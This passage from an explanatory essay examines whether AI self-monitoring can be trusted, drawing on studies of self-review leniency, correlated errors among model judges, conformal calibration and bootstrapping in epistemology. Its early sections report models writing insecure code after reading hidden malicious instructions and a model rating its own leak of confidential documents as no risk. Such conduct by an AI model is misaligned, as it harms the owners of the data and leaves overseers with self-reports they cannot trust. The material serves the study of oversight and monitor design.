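One experiment used repairs to real software, and a repair counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a fresh context, its ratings separated working repairs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the repair was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. The ratings rose mainly for failing repairs. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's repairs stayed at 0.99 in both arrangements, so the layout of the conversation alone was not enough to cause the drop.

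Other tests produced larger changes. In one, the models wrote insecure code after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project's files, and a model was five times more likely to approve such code when reviewing it as its own earlier output. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts towards greater severity were between five and ten times less common than shifts towards leniency.

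Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference. Average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The leniency came from the work's position in the conversation, usually combined with the model having produced the work. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency.

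These results support the second position less than the drops suggest. In a fresh context, GPT-5 ranked the repairs almost perfectly, even though it had the same parameters and training as the model that wrote the faulty code. Developers can therefore remove most of the problem by moving the work into a new conversation. However, an AUROC so close to 1 suggests that the failing repairs were fairly easy to recognize, and Khullar and colleagues warn that their tasks were simpler than long real-world jobs.

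The effect extends from rating errors to correcting them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The errors ranged from answering that one plus one is three to faulty steps in longer maths solutions. His measure of the gap was

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

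The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which was a *reasoning model* (one trained to write out long working before it answers). At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of those in its own reply. Since the errors were identical in both places, the models had the knowledge to fix many of the ones they left uncorrected.

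Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "But", in collections of example answers that developers use to train chat models. In five ordinary collections, at least half of the examples contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When he trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

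So training had shaped how the models monitored themselves, which fits the second position. But one word could interrupt the faulty habit, and reasoning models showed little or none of it. This needn't conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding about extra reasoning. They let one model reason longer before rating finished work, while Tsui compared how differently trained models handled errors in unfinished work.

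An error that a researcher inserts is unusually easy to catch, because nothing in the model's own beliefs led to it. In the terms of Fleming and Daw's model, the noise behind the error is independent of the monitor's noise. Tsui instead collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual answers. When he presented these to the models as somebody else's, they fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, since they may not have known the right answers to the rest. For a user, failures of this kind are still the plainest case of the shared fault, because the same ignorance produces the error and hides it.

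A model needs the right answer to fix an error, but it can rank repairs just by scoring bad work below good work. This could explain why GPT-5 ranked its own repairs so well when models fixed so few of their own errors. The two results also came from different models and tasks, and Tsui's sample contained only errors that had survived the model's first attempt, which probably made them harder than average.

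### The same mistake in different models

Even if the monitor is a different company's model, overlap in the training text may lead both models to make the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used public results from two leaderboards:

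| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers. On Helm, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy, but only about 2 points higher when the models shared a developer. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or a basic design mattered more than accuracy, and each was associated with about 7 points more agreement. Buying a monitor from another company therefore brings some independence, but often not much.

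The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the problem, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Even people who had learned from entirely different books might choose the same plausible wrong answer. High agreement therefore shows that two models share errors, but not that shared training caused them. The cause hardly matters for a monitor, because a monitor that shares the error approves the wrong answer either way.

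Flawed questions can also inflate the figure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 chose the same option on each of six others. Some of this agreement arose because the question or answer key was faulty.

Recent models still show the pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but a vote that counts weak models equally with the best one can do worse than the best one even when their errors are independent. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one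 model was right, so the models don't all share the same gaps, but it is hard to know which model to believe on a given question.

Shared errors also distort how models judge one another. A judge that compares answers with its own will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge will mark a right answer wrong if its own answer differs.

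Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models judge answers from 39 models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. This association weakened when the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, but remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

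### Measuring the overlap

Defenders of internal signals can accept most of this evidence and still reject the second position's conclusion, because a monitor may share only some of the system's errors. A monitor that shares half of them can still catch many of the others, and a developer can measure the overlap and decide whether it is low enough.

Goel and colleagues begin with an existing measure called *error consistency*. Two accurate models will agree often merely because both are usually right, so the measure first works out how much agreement chance alone would produce. If the models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and err independently, both will be right or both wrong on a fraction

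*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

of questions. If the fraction actually observed is *c*ₒ, error consistency is

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

The measure *k* is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail on the same questions. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If this actually happens on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.5.

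If the two models have the same accuracy *a*, it follows from the definition of *k* that the second model, acting as the monitor, correctly answers a fraction *a*(1 − *k*) of the questions the first gets wrong. At 90% accuracy, that is 90% of the first model's errors if *k* is 0, 45% if *k* is 0.5, and 9% if *k* is 0.9. As in the table of correlated noise, the monitor becomes steadily less useful as the overlap grows, but it is useless only when the overlap is complete.

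Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a monitor that disagrees with a wrong answer could still raise an alarm. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a refined measure, CAPA, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each option. Its observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*)

where the sum runs over the options *o*. That is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities. CAPA then corrects for chance much as error consistency does. Across 130 models, it rose with accuracy, even when the analysis compared only models from different developers. As models improve, then, a second model may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Both models will also make fewer errors, so the total that slips past the check needn't rise.

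The measurements contradict the claim that shared optimisation makes every internal monitor worthless. They also suggest simple improvements, such as reviewing the work in a fresh context or choosing the reviewer whose past errors overlap least with the system's. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure still has little reason to trust the reply, because the chatbot is reviewing its own answer in the same conversation. Training that rewards a model for its own confidence could make this worse by tying the monitor's judgement more closely to the answer it is meant to check.

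Measuring overlap requires an answer key. CAPA's observed agreement can be calculated without one, but its correction for chance and error consistency both depend on how often each model is right. A monitor can't supply the key from its own beliefs without assuming the reliability being tested. The developer has to get the key from an outside source, for questions similar to those users will ask. Overlap might also be greater on hard questions, where monitoring matters most. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase on the harder questions in their tests, but those were multiple-choice questions with known answers.

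## The case for trust that is calibrated from outside

The third position treats an internal signal as a reading from an instrument. A baker can use an inaccurate oven dial after comparing it with a good thermometer. If the oven runs 20 degrees cooler than the dial shows, the baker can set the dial 20 degrees higher. That correction holds only while the oven stays the same. A new heating element could make it wrong, and the baker couldn't tell from the dial.

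A developer can do the same with a language model by recording a signal on questions with known answers and noting how often the model was right at each level of the signal. The signal may share the system's faults, but the record includes their effect on accuracy. A developer with such a record for Apple's on-device model would read its average stated confidence of 98.8% as roughly 29%. But the record can't add information that the signal lacks. That model's confidence ranked answers no better than guessing, so the corrected figure would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

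Much of the evidence for trusting internal signals already rests on such comparisons, since Gnosis and the probes were trained on answer keys. The remaining question is how much trust a comparison justifies, and for how long.

### A guarantee from 99 known answers

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a signal into a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. For a multiple-choice test, the standard procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, has four steps:

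1. Choose a score that is high when the model gives an answer little support. A common choice is *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that answer.
2. Take *n* questions with known answers that the model has not trained on, and compute the score of each correct answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the *k*th smallest as the threshold *q*, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error allowance.
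4. For each new question, return every option that scores *q* or less.

With 99 labelled questions and an allowance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. If it gives them 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, the set contains all four.

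To see why this works, add the score of the new question's correct answer to the 99 others. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set includes the correct answer whenever that score takes one of the first 90 places, which gives the coverage guarantee:

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This argument does not depend on the quality of the signal. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold will then be close to 0.9, each option will have about a 90% chance of inclusion, and the average set will contain 3.6 of the four options. Coverage is still 90%, but the sets are almost useless. A good signal gives the same coverage with much smaller sets.

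Users often want one answer, so a developer might have the system answer only when the set contains a single option and abstain otherwise. With random scores, it would answer about one question in 280 and get a quarter of those right. The 90% guarantee applies to the sets across all questions, not specifically to the questions the system answers. Developers who want to limit wrong answers directly can use a related method, *conformal risk control*, which sets the threshold based on the errors. With a poor signal, that method also makes the system abstain often.

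The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 questions, the coverage from a particular sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 questions, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. The guarantee averages over kinds of question too. If 90% of a legal assistant's questions concern famous cases and 10% concern obscure ones, its sets could always include the right answer for the famous cases and never for the obscure ones. A developer can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, but only after identifying the group and labelling enough examples from it.

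### When the calibrated system is no longer the one in use

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones is called *exchangeability*. Formally, it means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Each score depends on both the question and the model, so a change in either can break the assumption. After a collapse, the 99 calibration scores come from the old system and the new score comes from a different one, so the threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Further training also changes the system, even if outside checks supply the rewards.

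Narrowing alone can do this. Developers can sharpen a model's probabilities by lowering its *temperature*, a number that divides the token scores before they are normalized. Halving the temperature turns the 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% above into about 92%, 7%, 0.7% and 0.3%. The ranking stays the same, but the second option now falls below the 15% cutoff and drops out of the set, even if it is the correct answer. Answer collapse has a similar effect, though it can also change the ranking.

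Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the damage on eight small language models. They ran each model at a temperature of 0.5 with its weights stored in a compressed 4-bit form. They then calibrated it either under those settings or under one of 11 other combinations of temperature and compression. The questions and the trained model stayed the same, and the target was 90%. Average coverage across the models was:

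| Test | Calibrated under the same settings | Under other settings, on average | Under the worst other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Low temperature was the most sensitive condition. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all the temperatures in use, coverage under mismatch on MMLU-Pro was 84.2%. Using the most cautious threshold from all 12 combinations restored the target coverage in nearly every case, but it made the prediction sets larger.

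Changing the questions can do similar harm. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on one academic subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones improved coverage for all 16 models but made the prediction sets modestly larger. The method requires a batch of the new questions but not their answers.

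A change in difficulty between calibration and use is a particular problem, because developers often have more labels for easy questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model with a threshold set on easy questions had a 23.3% error rate on hard ones, against a target of 10%. In other setups, the system abstained on every question.

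The same weakness affects longer answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a Qwen model's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. Factuality also fell sharply when they inserted plausible false claims into the answers. Calibrating on answers with a similar share of false claims brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then deleted every claim in many more answers, and an empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims.

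Some changes in the data have little effect on coverage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of subpopulations in a hallucination-detection task, and standard conformal prediction stayed roughly on target, although its results varied more than those of an adapted method. A broken assumption removes the guarantee, but a developer needs new labels to find out whether coverage has fallen.

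### What rechecking costs

Suppose a system was right 90% of the time at calibration, and its developer wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 80%. The developer takes a random sample of current answers, checks each against an outside source and counts the errors. Two risks determine how many checks this takes. Here the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 90%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 80%. The usual approximation gives

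*n* = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two risks. The approximation is slightly optimistic because errors come in whole numbers. With 69 checks, an alarm at 12 or more errors has a 75% chance of detecting the fall. An exact calculation gives 78 checks, with an alarm at 13 or more errors.

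The cost depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in accuracy | Checks needed (approximate formula) |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 |
| 90% to 89% | about 5,700 |

The same arithmetic applies to coverage. Detecting a drop from 90% to 64%, about the average on MMLU-Pro in Doula and Mühlhäuser's mismatched tests, takes only 14 checks by the exact method. Slow decay takes many more checks to detect than a severe collapse. A collapse confined to rare questions can also go unnoticed in an average unless the developer samples those questions separately.

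A developer who suspects a change can also skip the test and recalibrate. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) moved thresholds for reasoning models from an easier dataset to a harder one, and for two models the error rate rose to several times the target. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset restored control of the error rate in every case, although the systems then answered fewer questions. So few labels can be enough because the method sets a more cautious threshold when the sample is small. With a target error rate of 10%, the method needs at least nine labelled questions; with fewer, it abstains on every question.

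Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. A developer who ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *WATCH* (2025) instead use sequential tests, which control the risk of false alarms as monitoring continues.

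### Monitors that borrow a few labels

Labels often arrive late or never (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, 2026), so developers would like to monitor models mostly with an internal signal. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a signal could detect a collapse in image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled images. One common method adjusts the model to make its predictions more certain, which can lower its uncertainty whether or not the predictions are right.

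Their monitor therefore doesn't take uncertainty at face value. After each adjustment, it runs the changed model on the same 1,000 labelled images and finds the level of uncertainty that best separates right from wrong predictions. It then flags new images above that level and estimates a minimum error rate, roughly

error rate ≥ (share of new images flagged) − (share of labelled images flagged although correct)

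with an allowance for chance. When Schirmer and colleagues made a model collapse by adjusting it too aggressively, it put every image in one class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly after the error rate rose. In a separate test with increasingly noisy images, a simpler monitor that treated uncertainty as the error rate missed the rise in errors in all but one case.

This is good evidence for the third position, because the signal came from the collapsing model and still worked after being corrected with labelled images. But those images came from the original data, and the estimate assumes that false flags don't become much more common on new images. Testing that assumption requires labels for the new images. Uncertainty was too weak a signal for models that adjusted only their last layer, so the monitor needed a different one.

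A monitor can also lose the evidence of a change if the signal it watches adapts along with the system. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting systems that learn from their recent errors while a monitor watches the same errors. After a lasting change in the data, the system adjusted within the length of one forecast, and its errors stopped showing the change. The errors of a frozen copy of the original model stayed high.

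The monitor also raised false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 target values, and their errors were not exchangeable. In simulations without any real change, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when the forecasts did not overlap, but in 58 or 59 when they did. A developer should therefore keep a fixed reference, such as a frozen model or an untouched set of labelled questions, and confirm that the monitor's assumptions hold.

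### Who checks the checker?

One objection is that the outside check must itself be trustworthy. Answer keys contain mistakes, and court clerks can overlook a ruling. If we can't trust the signal without a check, the check seems to need its own check, and so on without end.

The third position needs a checker whose errors are independent of the system's, but the checker can be imperfect. Suppose a clerk marks 5% of answers wrongly, at random. A model with 90% accuracy will then appear to have 86%, and one with 80% will appear to have 77%. The fall can still be detected, but by the approximate formula it takes 106 checks instead of 69. If the clerk instead looked up the answers by asking the same model, any errors the model repeated would be marked correct, and extra checks would not expose them.

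Independent checks also provide stronger evidence when they agree. In the *Varghese* affair, the court's clerk could have been mistaken, but the docket number and Schwartz's own failed search also indicated that the case did not exist. For the case to be real, several different kinds of error would have had to coincide, none of which depended on ChatGPT's parameters.

This reply explains how fallible instruments can correct one another, which is all a developer needs to decide how far to trust a signal. It doesn't end the regress in principle, because someone who doubts every source at once won't accept agreement among several of them. The developer's hardest task is to notice when two checks share a source, as when the writers of an answer key used a chatbot to draft it.

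### Where nobody has the answer

Reports are hard to check when they seem to be the only source of the facts. Philosophers have debated this problem for people's reports of their own experiences. According to Mckilliam (2025), sceptics argue that experience is private and introspection complex, so errors in these reports may be impossible to detect. He adds that casually appealing to the practice of comparing reports with other evidence does not answer the sceptics. Pauen argues that measurement from outside gives access to the mind independently of introspection. If he is right, agreement between a report of pain and a measurement of it would be evidence for both, even if neither is infallible.

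For a language model, the gap is often temporary or partial. A forecast can be checked after the event, and a program may be able to check some steps of a proof that nobody has checked. Until then, a developer can calibrate the signal on similar questions with known answers, but the results on new subjects and harder questions show that this calibration can transfer unreliably.

Some methods try to calibrate a model without labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed after calibration, the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. However, one version did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between sets of maths problems. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

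In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrated image classifiers on the models' own guesses about new images. This reduced the loss of coverage, again with larger prediction sets. Their guarantee depends on how far the images within each class have changed, which is hard to measure without knowing each new image's class.

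A developer without labels can still find contradictions, which show that at least one answer is wrong, and can detect changes in a model by comparing it with a frozen copy. Neither test shows which answer is correct. Under the third position, the signal's reliability remains unknown without labels, so it makes sense to limit what depends on it and check whatever parts of the answer can be checked. For example, a lawyer can look up every case cited in an argument, even though there is no way to look up whether the argument will persuade a judge.

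## Whether a reasoner can vouch for its own reliability

A driver who doubts a car's fuel gauge can check the tank with a dipstick, but a dipstick can't settle a doubt about eyesight in general, because reading it takes eyesight. Fallible instruments can correct one another when their errors are independent, but people have no independent instrument for checking all their faculties at once. Since at least Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, philosophers have asked whether people may trust those faculties anyway. Statisticians and logicians have reached precise results on narrower versions of the question, for forecasters and for mathematical theories.

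### Circular support for perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability needs premises from that same source. Suppose a man believes there is a goldfinch outside his kitchen window. If a friend checks, she relies on her own eyes, and if a camera records the scene, somebody has to look at the photograph. Arguing that people who trust their senses make successful predictions also relies on perception, since somebody has to observe that the predictions came true. Alston thinks perception is probably basic, along with memory, introspection and reasoning, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

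The simplest argument for trusting perception is its track record. Someone lists many beliefs formed by looking or listening, finds that most of them, say 97%, were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, so the argument isn't *logically circular*. But whoever compiled the list relied on perception to find out which beliefs were true, a fault Alston named *epistemic circularity*.

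Alston then argues that such a track-record argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies the belief that one is there, as long as the viewer has no reason for doubt. The viewer then doesn't also need a justified belief that perception is reliable. The entries in the track record are justified without that belief, so they can justify the conclusion. Alston defends the supposition with a regress. If experience could justify a belief only together with a justified belief that experience is reliable, that combination would seem to need a justified belief in its own reliability, and so on without end. Some condition must be enough by itself, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't be the first one.

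Alston accepts that circular arguments have limits. They can't persuade anyone who really distrusts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. They also can't provide what he calls *fully reflective justification*, in which a person shows that every premise used is justified too. Anyone who attempts this for perception soon has to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. Alston concludes that no belief can have fully reflective justification. He doesn't think this limits what people can know, because a belief can be justified even if nobody has justified the principles it relies on.

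Alston's defence depends heavily on its opening supposition. A fortune-teller could compile an equally impressive record for tea leaves by using further readings to confirm their predictions. For Alston, the two cases differ because looking at a goldfinch justifies a belief and looking at tea leaves doesn't. That may be true, but neither record shows it, and the fortune-teller would find hers just as convincing. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought, and that he was right to be uneasy about it.

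### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

The best-known illustration of that cost comes from Vogel (2000), in *Reliabilism Leveled*. His target was *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, restates the example. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about that either way. She reasons as follows:

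1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the tank.
4. She repeats this on many days, at various levels of fuel, and notes a match every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Every step of this reasoning, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*, appears justified under reliabilism. Step 1 is justified because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and step 2 because the gauge is. The rest is a simple deduction followed by ordinary induction. Yet she has never checked the tank, and her conclusion seems worthless.

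Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, showed that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has a justified belief that the source is reliable. Alston's supposition about perception is a theory of that kind. Giving it up also creates a difficulty, because if people need to know that perception is reliable before they can learn anything by perceiving, it is hard to see how they could ever start. Titelbaum reports an argument by Van Cleve that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

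Titelbaum argues convincingly that Roxanne's procedure is flawed because it is a *no-lose investigation*. Before she starts, she knows that if the gauge is reliable she will end up with a justified belief that it is, and that nothing she does could give her evidence against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to make up convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear about conquests either way, so he learns nothing from the stories.

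Suppose the gauge has five marks, a broken gauge points to one of them at random, and Roxanne starts out thinking the gauge is equally likely to be working or broken. If she compares its readings with a dipstick, a working gauge will match every time and a broken one will match one time in five, so three matches in a row make the odds 125 to 1 that the gauge works. If she bootstraps instead, she will record a match every time whether or not the gauge works, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long she continues.

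### Which step fails?

A reliabilist could accept the conclusion that Roxanne has learned that her gauge works. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, rejects this using a similar example, in which someone tests his own colour vision by looking at cards and trusting what he sees. He knows beforehand that each card will count as a success, so the successes can't confirm anything. Cohen grants that the steadiness of the colours is some evidence of good colour vision, because they might have seemed to flicker or change. But it falls well short of showing that the vision is reliable, since someone who always saw red things as green would find the colours just as steady.

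Vogel proposed banning the use of any rule to justify believing that the rule itself is reliable. Cohen objects with a case in which a trustworthy oracle tells someone that his colour vision is reliable if it ever works a certain number of times in a row. Once he has counted enough successes, he can deduce that it is reliable. If the ban covers deductions, it stops him from accepting what follows from his justified beliefs. If it covers only inductions, it still allows the same absurd conclusion.

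Weisberg traces the fault to feedback. He proposes that if evidence doesn't support a conclusion directly, it can't support it through an intermediate conclusion drawn from that evidence. A gauge reading of "full" doesn't directly support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable, so it can't support that conclusion through a belief about the tank. Cohen replies that this rule also blocks a harmless step. Roxanne could believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but she couldn't conclude that the two match. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also finds the rule too broad and argues that more modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism.

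Cohen himself thinks no step fails. If a sound rule lets people infer "the card is red" from "the card looks red", someone who hasn't yet seen the card can suppose that it looks red, apply the rule to that supposition, and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. The same works for every other colour. So anyone entitled to use the rule already has some justification for thinking that colours match their appearances, and looking at card after card adds nothing to that justification.

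This explains well why bootstrapping seems to make no progress. But it also gives people a reason to believe a contingent fact about the world before they have looked at anything, which Cohen admits is surprising. Van Cleve objects that such a rule justifies a belief only when its condition actually holds. The card has to look red to the person, and supposing that it does isn't enough. If he is right, the problem remains unsolved. Cohen defended his answer in *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016), and the dispute is over whether rules about evidence work inside a supposition as the rules of logic do. On either view, Roxanne's tenth reading gives her no better reason to trust the gauge than her first.

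### The pilot who may lack oxygen

Roxanne has no evidence about her gauge, but a harder case arises when a reasoner has evidence that her own reasoning may be unreliable. *Lucky to Be Rational* (Elga 2008, unpublished) describes such a case. In a typical version, a pilot calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then learns that at her altitude she may well have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Her calculation is in fact correct. Should she become less confident in it?

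The warning is *higher-order evidence*, or evidence about how well she has responded to her other evidence. It gives her no new information about the fuel. Repeating the calculation would help only a little, because she would be using the same brain under the same conditions, and the two attempts would share much of their error, like the correlated samples in Fleming and Daw's model.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people in such situations should lower their confidence. In one of his examples, a man is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he easily concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then hears that his coffee contained a drug that makes most people bad at logic puzzles. Christensen thinks the man should become much less sure of his answer, even though the premises still guarantee it and the drug may not have affected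 him.

Without some restriction, the pilot could dismiss any warning of this kind. She could argue that the instruments show enough fuel, that she concluded there was enough fuel, and that her mind is therefore working well. That is Roxanne's argument with a brain in place of the gauge. Christensen's remedy is to *bracket* the original reasoning, which means leaving it out when she estimates how reliable she is. Suppose that half of all pilots at her altitude are impaired, and that impaired pilots get such calculations right 60% of the time and unimpaired ones 99%. Her confidence should then be

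0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795

or about 80%, which is too low to stake a flight on. Someone on the ground with the same instrument readings and plenty of oxygen needn't lower his confidence at all. Bracketing also has a cost, as Christensen recognizes. The pilot has to give good evidence about the fuel less weight than it deserves, so she falls short of one ideal of rationality in order to respect another.

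Lasonen-Aarnio (2014), in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*, doubts that rationality requires this. Suppose the right rule is to believe what the instruments support, and the pilot has followed it correctly. The warning is evidence that she may have misapplied it, so a second rule requires her to lower her confidence. But she could also receive evidence that she had misapplied the second rule, and then she would need a third. The alternative is a single rule that covers every possible situation, including those in which she has evidence of misapplying it. Because that rule already takes such evidence into account, the evidence can't require her to depart from it. At some point, then, it is rational to keep following the correct rule despite evidence of having misapplied it. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why that shouldn't already hold for the fuel calculation.

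She can still explain why ignoring the warning seems wrong. A pilot who ignores it has a bad habit, because she would also ignore it if her calculation were mistaken. On this view, the fault lies in how the pilot generally manages her beliefs, and the belief itself is still supported.

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, helps explain why both sides seem to have a point. She distinguishes how accurate a plan would make someone who carried it out perfectly from how accurate it would make someone who merely adopted it. Trusting whatever the instruments really support would be an excellent plan if the pilot could be sure of carrying it out. But if she adopts it and is sometimes hypoxic, she will trust some wrong calculations. With the figures above, the average squared error is about 0.20 if she is 99% confident in every result and about 0.16 if she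 is 80% confident. Christensen's advice is therefore the better policy for a pilot who might be hypoxic. Lasonen-Aarnio's regress remains, because the pilot also needs a working mind to lower her confidence by the right amount.

### A forecaster certain of its own calibration

The pilot's figure of 80% came from the records of other pilots. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers what a *coherent* forecaster must believe about its own record, regardless of anyone else's. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it updates them by those laws as each outcome arrives.

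On day *i* the forecaster gives a probability *p*ᵢ of rain, based on all earlier outcomes. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Now select some of the days by any rule that doesn't look at that day's weather or later weather, for example all days with a forecast between 69% and 71%. Dawid's theorem says that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster gives probability 1 to

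(1/*k*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) → 0

where the sum runs over the first *k* selected days and *k* grows without limit. The forecaster is therefore certain that in the long run it will rain on about 70% of the days for which it says 70%.

The proof treats the forecasts as bets in a fair game. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected value of *y*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, so the expected error on each day is zero whatever happened before. Divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on. Each original error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variances of the divided errors add up to at most

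(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

If a fair game has finite total variance, the running total of winnings settles to a fixed number with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the undivided errors shrinks to zero.

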